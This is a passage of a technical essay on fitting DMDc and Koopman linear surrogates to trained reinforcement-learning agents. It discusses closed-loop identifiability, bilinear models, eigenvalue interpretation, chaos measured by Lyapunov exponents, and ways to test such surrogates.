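Noise in the recorded inputs has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues show that it shrinks the fitted $B$ towards zero and shifts its effect into $A$. If the inputs in the example have a random part of 0.1 and the noise is equally large, their formula gives $b = 0.5$ and $a = 1.03$. As the noise grows, $b$ approaches 0 and $a$ approaches 0.98, the closed-loop value. In their simulations the eigenvalues of $A$ grew instead, because the direction of the shift depends on whether inputs reinforce or oppose the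 state. A simulator records actions exactly, so this is mainly a concern for physical systems.

### Discrete actions help in part

In CartPole, an agent that always takes its preferred action is deterministic, but its policy is still not linear because it can only push left or right with full force. If the preferred push depends on the sign of a combination $w$ of the state variables, and $w$ is normally distributed, the best linear function of the state explains $2/\pi$, or 64 per cent, of the variance of the push. The remaining 36 per cent keeps the push from being exactly collinear with the state, so DMDc has a unique solution.

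That solution depends on the environment's being linear. The agent never takes both actions in the same state, so the effect of a push has to come from comparing different states, and any curvature in $g$ can distort the comparison. A made-up example takes this to the extreme:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.08\,x_t + u_t + c\,x_t^3, \qquad u_t = -0.10\,x_t - d\,x_t^3.$$

The policy is nonlinear, and state and input are not collinear. But the policy's equation can be solved for $x_t^3$, which makes the environment's cubic term a combination of $x_t$ and $u_t$. If $c = d/2$, the result is $x_{t+1} = 1.03\,x_t + 0.5\,u_t$. This fit is unique and has zero error, but both coefficients are wrong. The condition that Huang and colleagues state therefore guarantees a single answer, but that answer can be wrong when the environment is nonlinear. The error should be small for CartPole, which is close to linear, but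 Acrobot and LunarLander are too nonlinear to expect the same.

Time delays can undo even the partial protection in CartPole. An agent that holds the pole nearly still must often alternate between left and right, because each push changes the angular velocity by 0.29 radians per second and two in a row would double that. If it alternates strictly, each push is the opposite of the last one. The stacked states already show the last push, so in a linear environment the current push is an exact linear function of the lifted state, and the ambiguity returns in full for the difference between left and right. Real agents do not alternate strictly, but the better they balance, the closer they may come to it. (This follows from the equations; Redman does not report how predictable the actions are.)

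### Three reasons for A and B to change during training

Training does not change the environment map. If every checkpoint supplied the same states with actions chosen independently of the policy, DMDc would return the same $A$ and $B$ each time. A change in the fitted matrices must therefore have at least one of three causes: the agent visits different states, the estimates mix the policy's feedback with the environment's dynamics, or the fitting procedure handles the data differently.

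Redman's explanation is that the states change. The paper argues that different behaviours can "demonstrate different aspects" of $g$, and a linear fit to a nonlinear map does depend on where the data lie. The leak calculated above grows as actions become more predictable. The fitting procedure can also contribute if an energy threshold sets the rank or if episode lengths change.

These causes affect what an eigenvalue of $A$ can mean. If the regression separated environment from policy perfectly, $A$ would describe the environment with the actions supplied from outside. For CartPole near the upright position, its largest eigenvalue would then be about 1.08 for both a novice and an expert. The better the separation, the less $A$ depends on the agent, except through the states the agent visits. Redman interprets a maximum eigenvalue closer to 1 as a sign that the agent's trajectories are more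 stable. That interpretation fits the closed-loop matrix, $A + BK$, better than $A$.

The resetting experiment would help distinguish the causes. If $A$ still changed between checkpoints when every recorded state was paired with every action, the leak could not be responsible. If the change also remained with a fixed rank and equal weight for each episode, the visited states would be the most likely explanation. If the change disappeared when the actions were independent of the states, the original trend would have come from the policy's predictability. These tests can be run on the saved agents without new training runs.

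### Direct, indirect and joint identification

Control engineers often have to identify a system while a controller is running, because an aircraft or a chemical plant may be unsafe without one. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* sorts the methods for doing this into three groups.

The *direct approach* ignores the feedback and fits a model to the system's inputs and outputs, as DMDc does. It requires no knowledge of the controller, which can be arbitrarily complex. If the data are informative and the model can describe both the system and its noise, the estimates are consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the amount of data grows.

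The second requirement matters when sensors are noisy, because the controller reacts to the noise and the input becomes correlated with the measurement errors. In Enqvist's example, which uses 10,000 samples from a simple system under feedback, a model of the right order gives a biased estimate if its description of the noise is too simple, and an accurate one if that description is correct. The bias is small if outside signals dominate the input and the noise is weak. A robot would have sensor noise, unlike Redman's simulated environments.

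Enqvist also warns that standard subspace methods are typically not consistent on closed-loop data. SubspaceDMDc, which Huang and colleagues recommend for systems with hidden variables, builds on such a method. They acknowledge that separating state from input can be intractable when the input is a linear function of the state, and point to subspace methods designed for closed loops. Modeling an agent that sees only part of its environment would probably require one of those methods.

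The *indirect approach* requires a known controller and a measured outside signal $r$, such as a target position that someone varies. In the simplest case the signal adds to the action, so $u_t = Kz_t + r_t$ and

$$z_{t+1} = (A + BK)z_t + Br_t.$$

Since $r_t$ does not depend on the state, regressing $z_{t+1}$ on $z_t$ and $r_t$ gives $A + BK$ and $B$. Subtracting $BK$ leaves $A$. Any error in the assumed controller causes an error in this estimate of $A$. Enqvist notes that the variance is also typically higher than with the direct approach.

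The *joint approach* treats inputs and outputs together as responses to the outside signal and the noise. One variant first estimates the part of the input that comes from the outside signal, then uses only that part to fit the system.

A CartPole agent has no target signal, but an agent that samples its actions has a substitute. The analyst can run the policy network on each recorded state, compute the average action, and subtract it from the action taken. The remainder averages to zero in every state, so it has no correlation with any function of the state, linear or not. Regressing the next state on this remainder alone estimates $B$, and the formula for known $B$ then gives $A$. In the cubic example above, with random draws added to the policy, this would recover $b = 1$ instead of 0.5. The estimate becomes noisy as the policy becomes less random, and it is unavailable once the policy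 is deterministic. (The procedure is an inference from the joint approach, not something that Redman or Enqvist proposes for agents.)

### A closed-loop method for Koopman models

Dahdah and Forbes (2024), in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, adapt the indirect approach to lifted states. Their controller is linear and known, and may have its own internal state. They stack the controller's state on the environment's lifted state and use the target signal as the input. They then fit the closed-loop matrices and the environment's $A$ and $B$ in one optimisation, constrained by the known structure of the loop.

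Without the constraint, an analyst could fit the closed loop, extract $A$ and $B$ by least squares, and reconnect the same controller, but the resulting loop can differ from the fitted one. In a test by Dahdah and Forbes, the reconnected loop had different eigenvalues, some of them outside the unit circle, so a stable loop had become unstable. With the constraint, the eigenvalues did not change.

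The first experiment simulates a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring whose stiffness includes a cubic term. A controller makes the mass follow a target that jumps at random between two positions, and the training measurements contain noise. The lifted state combines the position with 6 delayed copies and 50 radial basis functions, which depend on the distance from chosen points. On a noise-free test episode, the closed-loop method predicts the position with a root-mean-square error of 3.2 per cent of the peak, compared with 3.3 per cent for extended DMD, a direct fit on the same lifted state. A classical linear model has an error of 4.7 per cent when fitted directly and 20.4 per cent when fitted indirectly. The Koopman models clearly improved the predictions here, but the closed-loop method was barely more accurate than extended DMD.

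The second experiment uses a real rotary pendulum, in which a motor turns an arm to balance a pendulum upright. This is close to CartPole, except that the controller is linear and the motor voltage is continuous. The training set has 30 episodes of 20 seconds, sampled 500 times a second. Varying targets and an extra voltage disturb the pendulum as strongly as possible without making it fall. Sensor noise is low, and without regularisation the direct and closed-loop fits give the same model.

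The differences appear when the analyst chooses how strongly to regularise. The pendulum is unstable without its controller, so even an accurate model of the pendulum alone makes predictions that diverge. Dahdah and Forbes compared two ways of scoring a candidate model, on its own and with the controller connected. The average $R^2$ over 20 test episodes, where 1 is a perfect prediction, was as follows.

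| Fit | Strength chosen with the controller connected | Strength chosen without the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.897 | diverges |
| Closed-loop method | 0.893 | 0.322 |

Scoring models without the controller favoured extreme regularisation, because only a model in which the pendulum is wrongly stable makes bounded predictions. The direct fit then also gave an unstable closed loop, although the controller stabilises the real pendulum. The closed-loop method correctly gave a stable loop but still made the pendulum itself stable. The scoring method mattered far more than the fitting method, and scoring the direct fit with the controller required only reconnecting the controller after fitting.

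An analyst can do the same for an agent without new theory. The surrogate predicts the next state, the policy network computes an action from it, and the surrogate uses both to predict the following state. Predictions over 20 or 50 steps then remain meaningful even when $A$ is unstable, and they reveal an incorrect $B$ when one-step errors on the recording cannot.

The fitting method is harder to transfer. Dahdah and Forbes leave nonlinear and unknown controllers to future work. The analyst knows a policy network exactly from its weights, and a plain feedforward network has no internal state. But the network is nonlinear, so no fixed $K$ describes it. The analyst could replace it with its linear approximation near a chosen state, but the approximation is valid only near that state and fails for a policy that switches between two pushes. The analyst could instead include the network's average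 action in the lifted state. The controller is then linear in $z$ by construction, but the model must also predict the next average action linearly, which is difficult if it jumps. Either way, the method needs an outside signal, so the analyst would have to add random variation to the actions or use the agent's own sampling.

### Modelling the closed loop itself

To study how the trained agent behaves, an analyst may not need to separate $A$ from $B$. Plain DMD leaves out the actions and approximates the closed loop $F$ directly. In the example from the DMDc paper, it gives the correct closed-loop factor of 0.5, while DMDc gives 0.25. The fit needs only states that vary in every direction. However, the model has no input matrix, so it can't be used to analyse controllability, and it has to predict the agent's choices as well as their effects. For a CartPole agent whose pushes are 64 per cent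 predictable from the current state, the error in predicting those pushes alone adds a mean squared error of about 0.011 over the four state variables, just above Redman's limit of 0.01.

The alternative is to keep DMDc, run a second regression, $u_t \approx \hat K z_t$, on the same data, and examine $A + B\hat K$. With the fitted values $A = 0.25$, $B = -0.25$ and $\hat K = -1$, this gives the correct $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Without truncation, $A + B\hat K$ equals the plain DMD matrix, so the second regression adds no information about the closed loop.

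The share of an input's variance that the state explains, $R^2$, measures how far the separate estimates of $A$ and $B$ can be trusted. The standard error of the input's estimated effect is $1/\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ times what it would be for an input of the same variance that is unrelated to the state. This factor is 1.7 when $R^2$ is 64 per cent and 10 when it is 99 per cent. Reporting $R^2$ for every checkpoint would show whether the two matrices become harder to separate as training proceeds.

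When actions are discrete, the fitted $\hat K$ depends on the range of states the agent visits as well as on its policy. For a policy that switches on the sign of $w$, the best linear gain is about $0.8/\sigma_w$, where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of $w$. An agent that keeps its states within half the range therefore has twice the fitted gain, even if it switches at the same boundary. A change in $A + B\hat K$ does reflect a change in the closed loop as the agent runs it, but the cause can be smaller disturbances as well as a different policy. Starting all checkpoints from the same set of states would reduce the difference in range early in each episode, but not later, after the agents have steered the system to different states.

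## What one linear model loses of a nonlinear loop

Actions that vary independently of the state allow DMDc to separate $A$ from $B$, but they do not make the environment linear. DMDc uses the same two matrices in every state and adds the effect of the action to the effect of the state. In a nonlinear environment, one action can have different effects in different states, and a small deviation can grow in one region and shrink in another.

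### How Koopman theory treats inputs

The Koopman operator is defined for a map that gives the next state from the current state alone. The environment map $g$ also depends on the action $u$, so Mezić and colleagues hold $u$ constant. Each value of $u$ then gives a map with its own Koopman operator, and together these operators form the *Koopman control family*. CartPole has two such operators, one for each push direction, and LunarLander has four. During an episode, the policy determines which operator applies at each step.

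If a finite list of functions is closed under every operator in the family, each action has its own matrix, and the lifted state obeys $z_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}(u_t)\,z_t$. When the lifted state includes a constant, DMDc is the special case in which the action, through the term $Bu$, changes only the column that multiplies the constant. With one-hot actions, the actions' matrices can therefore differ only by a constant offset.

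A one-dimensional system shows what goes wrong. The map $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t$ is already linear. Adding $x^2$ to the list of coordinates gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 = a^2x_t^2 + 2a\,x_tu_t + u_t^2.$$

If $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t$, the new coordinate $x^2$ evolves as $x_{t+1}^2 = a^2x_t^2 + 2a\,x_tu_t + u_t^2$. The first term is linear in $x^2$. The last depends only on the input, so it can enter as an extra input, and it is constant if the input takes only two equal and opposite values. A model of the form $Az + Bu$ can't represent the product $2a\,x_tu_t$, because it predicts the same effect of a push in every state. With $a = 0.9$ and a push of $+0.5$, $x^2$ rises from 1 to 1.96 if $x$ starts at 1 but falls from 1 to 0.16 if $x$ starts at $-1$.

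The error matters only if another variable depends on $x^2$. In the earlier example, $x_1 \mapsto 0.9\,x_1$, $x_2 \mapsto 0.5\,x_2 + 0.31\,x_1^2$, the lifted model stays exactly linear when an input is added to $x_2$, but adding an input to $x_1$ creates a product of the input and $x_1$. In general, according to Mezić and colleagues, an exact linear model that contains the state exists only if, after a linear change of coordinates, the input never affects the variables that appear in nonlinear terms. Those variables must also have their own closed finite list. CartPole fails this test because every push affects the pole's angle and angular velocity, which appear in sines and squares in its equations, though the failure is very small near the upright position.

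A *bilinear* model includes the products:

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t + \sum_i u_{t,i}\,N_i z_t,$$

where $u_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th component of the input and each $N_i$ is a matrix. With one-hot actions, this amounts to fitting a separate linear model with its own offset for each action. The price is more coefficients. For LunarLander with a lifted state of 40 numbers, four separate models have 6,560 coefficients, compared with 1,760 for DMDc.

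Functions other than squares cause the same problem. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the chain rule. A lifted function changes at a rate equal to its slope times the state's rate of change, which depends partly on the input. Unless the function is linear in the variables that the input drives, its slope depends on the state, so the input's effect does too, even when the input is simply added in the original equations. The paper concludes that a linear surrogate is generally inaccurate for a nonlinear system with inputs, although it lists robots and drones on which one has worked well.

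Feedback makes the missing product harder to notice. Suppose $x_{t+1} = 1.08\,x_t + u_t$ and $u_t = -0.10\,x_t + v_t$, where $v_t$ is random and independent of the state. A linear fit on $x$, $x^2$ and a constant recovers the environment's factor of 1.08 for $x$. For $x^2$, the factor without input is $1.08^2 \approx 1.17$, but the fit gives the closed-loop factor, $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$. Because the controller counteracts the state, the product $x_tu_t$ is on average a negative multiple of $x_t^2$, and the fit includes it in the coefficient of $x_t^2$. The matrix $A$ then has one eigenvalue from the environment and one from the closed loop, even though the input varies enough to separate its linear effect from the state's. These results come from a hand calculation for normally distributed $x$ and $v$. Redman's stacks of recorded states avoid this error, but richer functions could introduce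 it.

Mezić and colleagues measured how much accuracy a linear model loses by omitting products of the input and the lifted state. They used a Duffing oscillator, here a mass that moves between two wells two units apart while an external force drives it. The lifted state consists of 15 polynomials in position and velocity. They ran each model on its own predictions for 150 steps from 10 new starting points. The median error was 1.06 for the linear model and 0.52 for the bilinear one. A model that multiplies several functions of the input by all 15 polynomials had a median error of 0.55, but its worst error was 2.98, compared with 2.11 for the linear model, so extra terms can make predictions worse from an unusual starting point. When they multiplied the input functions by only six of the polynomials, the worst error fell to 1.05.

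On a motor whose response rises and falls as the input increases, the bilinear model had nearly the same median error as the linear one (0.272 and 0.276). Models that included nonlinear functions of the input had median errors of about 0.01. An agent with discrete actions does not have this second problem, because any function of a one-hot action is a weighted sum of its components, but it can still have the first.

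### What the error bounds assume

Strässer and colleagues divide the error of a Koopman surrogate into two parts. The *projection error* arises because the list of functions is not closed, and more data do not reduce it. The *estimation error* arises because the data are finite. In one result they review, for systems without inputs, the number of samples required is proportional to $M^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, where $M$ is the number of functions, $\varepsilon$ the tolerated estimation error and $\delta$ the tolerated probability of exceeding it. Halving the tolerated estimation error therefore takes four times as many samples. The samples must be independent draws or come from a long trajectory of an ergodic system.

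For systems with inputs, the bounds that support guarantees about a controller apply to bilinear models. They have the form

$$\|r(x,u)\| \le c_x\|\Psi(x)\| + c_u\|u\|,$$

where $r$ is the one-step prediction error, $\Psi(x)$ is the lifted state, and $c_x$ and $c_u$ are constants. The bound shrinks to zero at the resting point, which allows a designer to prove that a controller brings the real system to rest there. A method called SafEDMD gives such a bound for the estimation error, with a chosen probability, but needs a separate assumption about the projection error. A kernel method covers both errors with certainty. It uses one function per data point, so the model grows with the data, and it requires several different inputs at each point.

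Recordings of an agent meet few of these conditions. The policy determines which states are visited, usually takes only one action in each, and produces short episodes. The resetting experiment described earlier would supply the different inputs that the kernel method needs, but the guarantee would still apply to a bilinear model. Strässer and colleagues report no comparable guarantee for the linear form that DMDc fits, so an analyst has to measure the linear model's error case by case.

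### The visited region sets the eigenvalues

A frictionless pendulum shows how strongly a linear model depends on where its data lie. With $\theta$ measured from the upright position and $g/l = 9.8$, where $g$ is here the acceleration of gravity and $l$ the pendulum's length,

$$\ddot\theta = 9.8\sin\theta.$$

Near the upright position, $\sin\theta \approx \theta$, and a deviation grows or shrinks as $e^{\pm\sqrt{9.8}\,t}$. With a step of 0.02 seconds, the eigenvalues are $e^{\pm 0.0626}$, or about 1.065 and 0.939, and a small tilt doubles in about 11 steps. Near the hanging position, the sign of the force reverses and the eigenvalues become $e^{\pm 0.0626i}$. Their magnitude is 1, so the pendulum's swing neither grows nor decays.

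The pendulum obeys the same equations at the bottom and at the top. If an agent learned to swing it up and hold it there, the agent's data would move from the bottom to the top, and the largest eigenvalue of a perfectly fitted $A$ would rise from 1 to 1.065. If an agent learned to bring an upright pendulum down, the eigenvalue would fall from 1.065 to 1. Neither change measures how steadily the agent controls the pendulum.

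A linear model fitted to data from both regions does not describe the system. Suppose the recording covers all angles evenly, with speeds unrelated to the angle. The best straight line through $\sin\theta$ then has a slope of $3/\pi^2 \approx 0.30$, and the largest eigenvalue is about 1.035. If the analyst instead measures the angle from the hanging position, the same coverage gives a pure oscillation with eigenvalues of size 1, so whether the model grows depends on where the analyst puts zero. These hand calculations ignore the jump where the angle wraps around. Acrobot's state contains sines and cosines of its angles, which removes the jump but creates products of speeds with sines and cosines.

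Numerical integration also affects eigenvalues this close to 1. If a simulator advances the hanging pendulum with Euler's method, the simplest, which computes each step from the old angle and old speed, the size of its eigenvalues rises from exactly 1 to 1.002. Over 500 steps, this enlarges a swing 2.7 times.

### Resting points, contacts and cycles

The Duffing oscillator with the settings of Mezić and colleagues has three resting points. Small deviations grow at the unstable point between the two wells and shrink at the bottom of each well. Linearising the equations by hand gives largest eigenvalues of about 1.040 and 0.988 respectively. A linear model fitted to a recording that stays in one well yields 0.988 and no sign of 1.040. Fitting a recording that covers all three points yields a mixture of the two behaviours, which depends on how long the system spent near each point. The same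 can happen with a trained agent that sometimes settles in one place and sometimes in another.

Contacts are even harder to model, because the dynamics change abruptly. LunarLander's state includes two flags, one per leg, that switch from 0 to 1 when the leg touches the ground. Suppose a craft flies for 200 steps, lands, and stands still for 50. A model that copies each flag from one step to the next is wrong in one transition out of 250. Its mean squared error for the flag is 0.004, below Redman's limit of 0.01. But if the model starts in flight and runs on its own predictions, it keeps the flag at 0 and so never predicts the landing.

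The flag also affects the eigenvalues. In this example, regressing the next flag on the current one, with a constant, gives a coefficient, and so an eigenvalue, of 0.995. Redman expects eigenvalues just below 1 from a slow, controlled descent, but this one would appear after any descent, as long as the craft stayed on the ground. A full fit would give a different number because height and speed also help to predict the flag. An analyst could check whether the flag is producing such an eigenvalue by refitting without the flags or by using only data from the flight.

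A *limit cycle* is a repeating motion that nearby motions approach, like the gait of a walking robot. A linear model can oscillate forever, but only at whatever amplitude it starts with. By contrast, an oscillation whose amplitude follows $r \mapsto r + 0.1\,r(1 - r^2)$ grows by about 10 per cent a step when it is very small, shrinks when $r$ exceeds 1, and repeats at $r = 1$. A small deviation from this cycle shrinks by 20 per cent a step. A fit to data from the cycle itself shows the constant oscillation but not this decay. The analyst has to push the system off the cycle and record its return to measure the decay. A richer list of functions can then represent both motions, since the Koopman operator has eigenvalues for the oscillation and for the decay towards it.

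### Chaos in trained agents

The standard test of Redman's assumption that good agents are not chaotic is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, which measures how fast two trajectories separate when they start almost together:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{|\delta_t|}{|\delta_0|},$$

where $\delta_t$ is their difference after $t$ steps. If $\lambda$ is positive and the trajectories nevertheless stay in a bounded region, the motion is chaotic. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses $1/\lambda$, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state lose their meaning.

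Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the Lyapunov exponent for agents on seven simulated tasks with continuous actions. For each task, they trained three agents with each of three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. From each of 20 starting states, they followed disturbances of size 0.0001 for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every 10 steps to keep them small. On the three simplest tasks, which include two versions of CartPole, SAC and TD3 agents had negative exponents and Dreamer V3 agents had positive ones. On the four tasks with a walking or running robot, agents trained with all three algorithms produced chaos. Without any actions, the exponent was zero on every task, so the chaos came from the agents' control.

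*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), by the same researchers, tests SAC and PPO, one of the two algorithms that Redman uses. The table combines results from both papers. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| Task and agent | Reward | Largest exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, Dreamer V3 | 979 | 0.025 |
| Walker, walking, Dreamer V3 | 949 | 0.161 |
| Walker, walking, PPO | 961 | 0.046 |
| Humanoid, walking, SAC | 920 | 0.192 |
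| Humanoid, walking, SAC after fine-tuning | 940 | 0.003 |
| Humanoid, walking, PPO | 28 | 0.012 |

An exponent of 0.161 means that a tiny difference grows by 17 per cent a step, or a thousandfold in 43 steps. The SAC humanoid walks well and is highly chaotic, while the PPO humanoid earns almost no reward and has a much smaller exponent. A chaotic agent can therefore earn a high reward, but high reward does not require chaos. Young and Pugeault fine-tuned the SAC agent to follow its own best recorded trajectory, which cut the exponent by a factor of more than 50 and slightly raised the reward. They attribute the chaos partly to reward functions that constrain only some of the state variables. The humanoid's walking reward, for example, covers the torso's height, angle and speed but does not constrain the limbs.

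None of these agents had discrete actions. For CartPole with its two fixed pushes, the equations lead to a stronger conclusion. If two states are close enough together, a deterministic policy almost always gives them the same push. The push then does nothing to bring them closer, and their difference grows as the environment map dictates, by about 8 per cent a step. The one-dimensional version is

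$$x_{t+1} = 1.08\,x_t - b\,\mathrm{sign}(x_t).$$

It keeps $x$ between $-b$ and $b$ forever, yet its Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 1.08 \approx 0.08$. By the same reasoning, any deterministic CartPole agent that could keep the pole up indefinitely would be chaotic. A difference of 0.0001 would grow a thousandfold in about 90 steps, well within an episode. (This argument follows from the linearised equations; Redman reports no exponents.)

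Control engineers have known about a similar effect for decades. Haller and Stépán (1996), in *Micro-Chaos in Digital Control*, analysed the small, irregular oscillations that often appear when a digital controller stabilises an unstable system. *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System* (2026) studies a laboratory pendulum on a rotating arm, where a delayed and quantised controller makes the equations of motion non-smooth. With continuous actions, a controller can push less hard as the pole approaches the upright position, which explains how SAC and TD3 could be stable on a similar task.

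Chaos of this kind does less damage to DMDc, which takes the pushes from the recording, than to a model of the closed loop alone, because no finite linear model can produce bounded chaotic motion by itself. A fitted matrix always has eigenvalues, even if the system's Koopman operator has a continuous spectrum, so finding them is not evidence that Redman's assumption holds. In Acrobot and LunarLander, episodes end when the agent succeeds, so the long-run exponent has no clear meaning, and growth over 20 or 50 steps is more useful.

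### Two surrogates that had to train a policy

Training an agent on a surrogate and then moving it to the real system is a harder use of the surrogate. Zeng, Linot and Graham (2022), in *Data-driven control of spatiotemporal chaos with reduced-order neural ODE-based models*, did this with DMDc. Their system was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which is chaotic, has one space dimension, and is used as a stand-in for turbulence. They described its state by 64 grid values and gave the agent four jets to reduce energy dissipation and power use. The training data were 40,000 transitions under random jet settings.

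The agent quickly brought the cost down in the DMDc model, but the same policy did worse than no control on the true equation. Zeng and colleagues found that it had exploited motions that exist only in the linear model. They also trained a nonlinear surrogate on the same transitions, using neural networks to compress the state to 12 numbers and predict its motion. The policy trained on this surrogate transferred well, reaching the same low-dissipation state from all 15 new starting points, usually within 150 time units. Both models used the same data, and the jet settings were random, so DMDc failed because of its linear form, not because of a lack of data or feedback in the recording. Zeng and colleagues fitted DMDc to the bare state, without delays or other functions, so a richer lift might have done better.

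Plotzki and Peitz (2026), in *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, show how the choice of training data can affect a surrogate model. They simulated a fluid between a hot lower plate and a cold upper one. Using PPO, they trained agents to control 12 heaters in the lower plate and reduce the heat that the moving fluid carries. In the surrogate, a neural network encodes the flow in 200 numbers, a linear model with an added action term advances them in time, and another network decodes the result. They trained one surrogate on 3,300 episodes of random actions and another, which they call policy-aware, on actions from a policy that kept improving alongside it. They tested every agent in the full simulation and scored it by the Nusselt number, the ratio of total heat transport to conduction alone, where lower is better.

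| Where the agent trained | Nusselt number | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Random-action surrogate | 3.31 | 6 min |
| Policy-aware surrogate | 2.97 | 17 min |
| Full simulation | 2.74 | 4 h 11 min |
| No control | 4.00 | – |

Agents trained on the random-action surrogate thus achieved 55 per cent of the improvement of those trained in the full simulation, and agents trained on the policy-aware one achieved 82 per cent. The difference comes from *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the states in the training data and those that the model later has to predict. Good agents merge the fluid's four rotating cells into two. Random actions hardly ever do, so the random-action surrogate had too little data to predict two-cell flows, and its agents stopped improving. The policy-aware surrogate could predict them, but it had less data on the original four-cell flow without control, where it was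 less accurate and exaggerated the disorder. Plotzki and Peitz combined the advantages of the policy-aware surrogate and the full simulation by starting training on the surrogate and finishing in the simulation, which gave a Nusselt number of 2.75 in 2 hours and 24 minutes.

These surrogates served to train agents, not to interpret them. During training, an agent searches for actions that score well, and this search can lead it to the model's errors. An analyst who fits a model to a finished agent's recordings runs no such search, so these failures do not show that Redman's fits are wrong. They do show that a model's accuracy on one set of states is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. For example, a surrogate fitted to an expert's CartPole data must extrapolate to predict what happens when a novice lets the pole tilt steeply.

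### How to test the surrogate of an agent

Redman does not state whether the reconstruction error covers new episodes or how many steps the model predicts without correction, both of which matter for judging the error. The analyst should set aside whole episodes for testing, because neighbouring transitions within an episode are nearly identical. The model then starts from a recorded stack in one of these episodes, receives the recorded actions, and runs on its own predictions for 5, 20 and 50 steps. The Duffing results above come from a test of this kind.

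In an unstable environment, even a perfect model magnifies an initial error. An error that grows 8 per cent a step is 47 times larger after 50 steps. To tell whether the environment or the model is responsible for the growth, the analyst can start the true simulator from a state that is off by the model's typical one-step error and measure how far it drifts. The environment explains the growth if the model drifts at a similar rate, while much faster drift comes from flaws in the model.

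The simplest baseline is a model that repeats the last state, which is also the baseline MASE uses. Its predictions soon become poor for a lander that descends quickly, but remain good even 50 steps ahead for an expert that holds a pole nearly still. A second useful baseline is a separate linear model for each action. If it predicts new episodes no better than DMDc does, the products of state and action that DMDc omits hardly matter for that agent. This should be the case for CartPole, where a push has nearly the same effect at every tilt, but seems much less likely for LunarLander.

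The analyst can test the eigenvalues of $A$ directly by resetting the simulator to a recorded state, changing one variable slightly, and replaying the same actions. The difference from the original run should grow or shrink as powers of $A$ predict. If the policy is allowed to respond to the change, the difference reflects the closed-loop dynamics instead. When the model's state is a stack of time-delayed measurements, changing only the current one produces a history that cannot occur, so the simulator has to run for a few steps after the change, until the whole stack comes from the perturbed run.

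To test $B$, the analyst starts the simulator and the surrogate from the same recorded state, gives both an action that the agent did not take there, and compares the next states. This test matters most when an explanation relies on actions the agent did not take. *Explaining data-driven control in autonomous systems* (Zou, Perrusquia Guzman and Guo, 2024) builds counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. It combines DMDc, which estimates the state transitions, with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.

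Such an explanation can be wrong even when the surrogate reproduces every recorded episode. If the agent's actions depend closely on the state, $B$ may not be identifiable from the recording. Even if it is, $B$ gives each action a single average effect. When a lunar lander tilts 30 degrees to one side, half of the main engine's thrust acts sideways, and when it tilts 30 degrees to the other side, the same amount acts in the opposite direction. Over recordings with equal tilts both ways, the average sideways effect is zero. A DMDc model fitted to these recordings would predict that firing the main engine would have pushed a tilted craft upwards but not sideways, an error that would show up if the simulator were reset to the tilted state and the engine fired.

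## Reading stability and controllability from the matrices

For CartPole with a stack of four states, the surrogate's matrices $A$ and $B$ have 256 and 32 entries. Redman summarises them with two numbers, the maximum eigenvalue norm of $A$ and the normalised rank of the controllability matrix. Both have exact meanings in linear control theory, but they describe the fitted model, and neither calculation includes the policy.

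### What the largest eigenvalue describes

With the input set to zero, the model is $z_{t+1} = Az_t$. The maximum eigenvalue norm, or spectral radius $\rho(A)$, is the factor by which the fastest-growing or slowest-fading part of $z$ changes in size per step in the long run. One-hot actions are never zero, so for an agent $\rho(A)$ describes how the gap between two trajectories that receive the same actions grows or shrinks.

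The closed-loop matrix $A + BK$ describes the agent's response to a disturbance, so that response doesn't affect the eigenvalues of $A$. In CartPole, where the pole is unstable, a maximum eigenvalue norm of 1.08 for $A$ would be correct even if the agent balances the pole well.

Li and Maulik (2025), in *SALSA-RL*, also compute a spectral radius for trained agents, but from a different matrix. They encode the agent's action as a short vector, and a neural network uses the current state to compute a matrix that advances this vector by one step. The spectral radius of this matrix describes how the actions evolve, and Li and Maulik stress that it guarantees nothing about the physical system. On CartPole, the spectral radius fluctuates around 1, which they attribute to the constant corrections that balancing requires. This does not confirm Redman's interpretation of values near 1, because Redman's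 $A$ describes the cart and pole, with the actions as external inputs.

The choice of functions in the lifted state also matters. If $x$ grows by a factor of 1.08 per step, $x^2$ grows by 1.17 and $x^3$ by 1.26, and all three factors are Koopman eigenvalues. A model that includes squares would therefore have a larger maximum eigenvalue magnitude for the same motion. When Brunton and colleagues designed a controller, including the square of an unstable variable with a growth rate of 0.1 added a coordinate with a rate of 0.2 that the linear model's inputs could not influence. Many standard packages return no controller for such a system. A lifted state that includes a constant has an eigenvalue of 1 whatever the agent does, so the maximum magnitude cannot fall below 1. Redman's stacks contain neither squares nor a constant.

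### Growth inside the unit circle

Eigenvalues smaller than 1 guarantee that deviations die out eventually. They can grow a great deal first. Take

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^t = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9^t & 2t \cdot 0.9^{\,t-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^t \end{bmatrix},$$

a matrix of the form that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses to illustrate the effect. Both eigenvalues are 0.9. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the first variable goes to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9, and reaches 7.7 after nine steps. It takes 44 steps to fall below 1 again. The second variable feeds the first faster than the first can decay.

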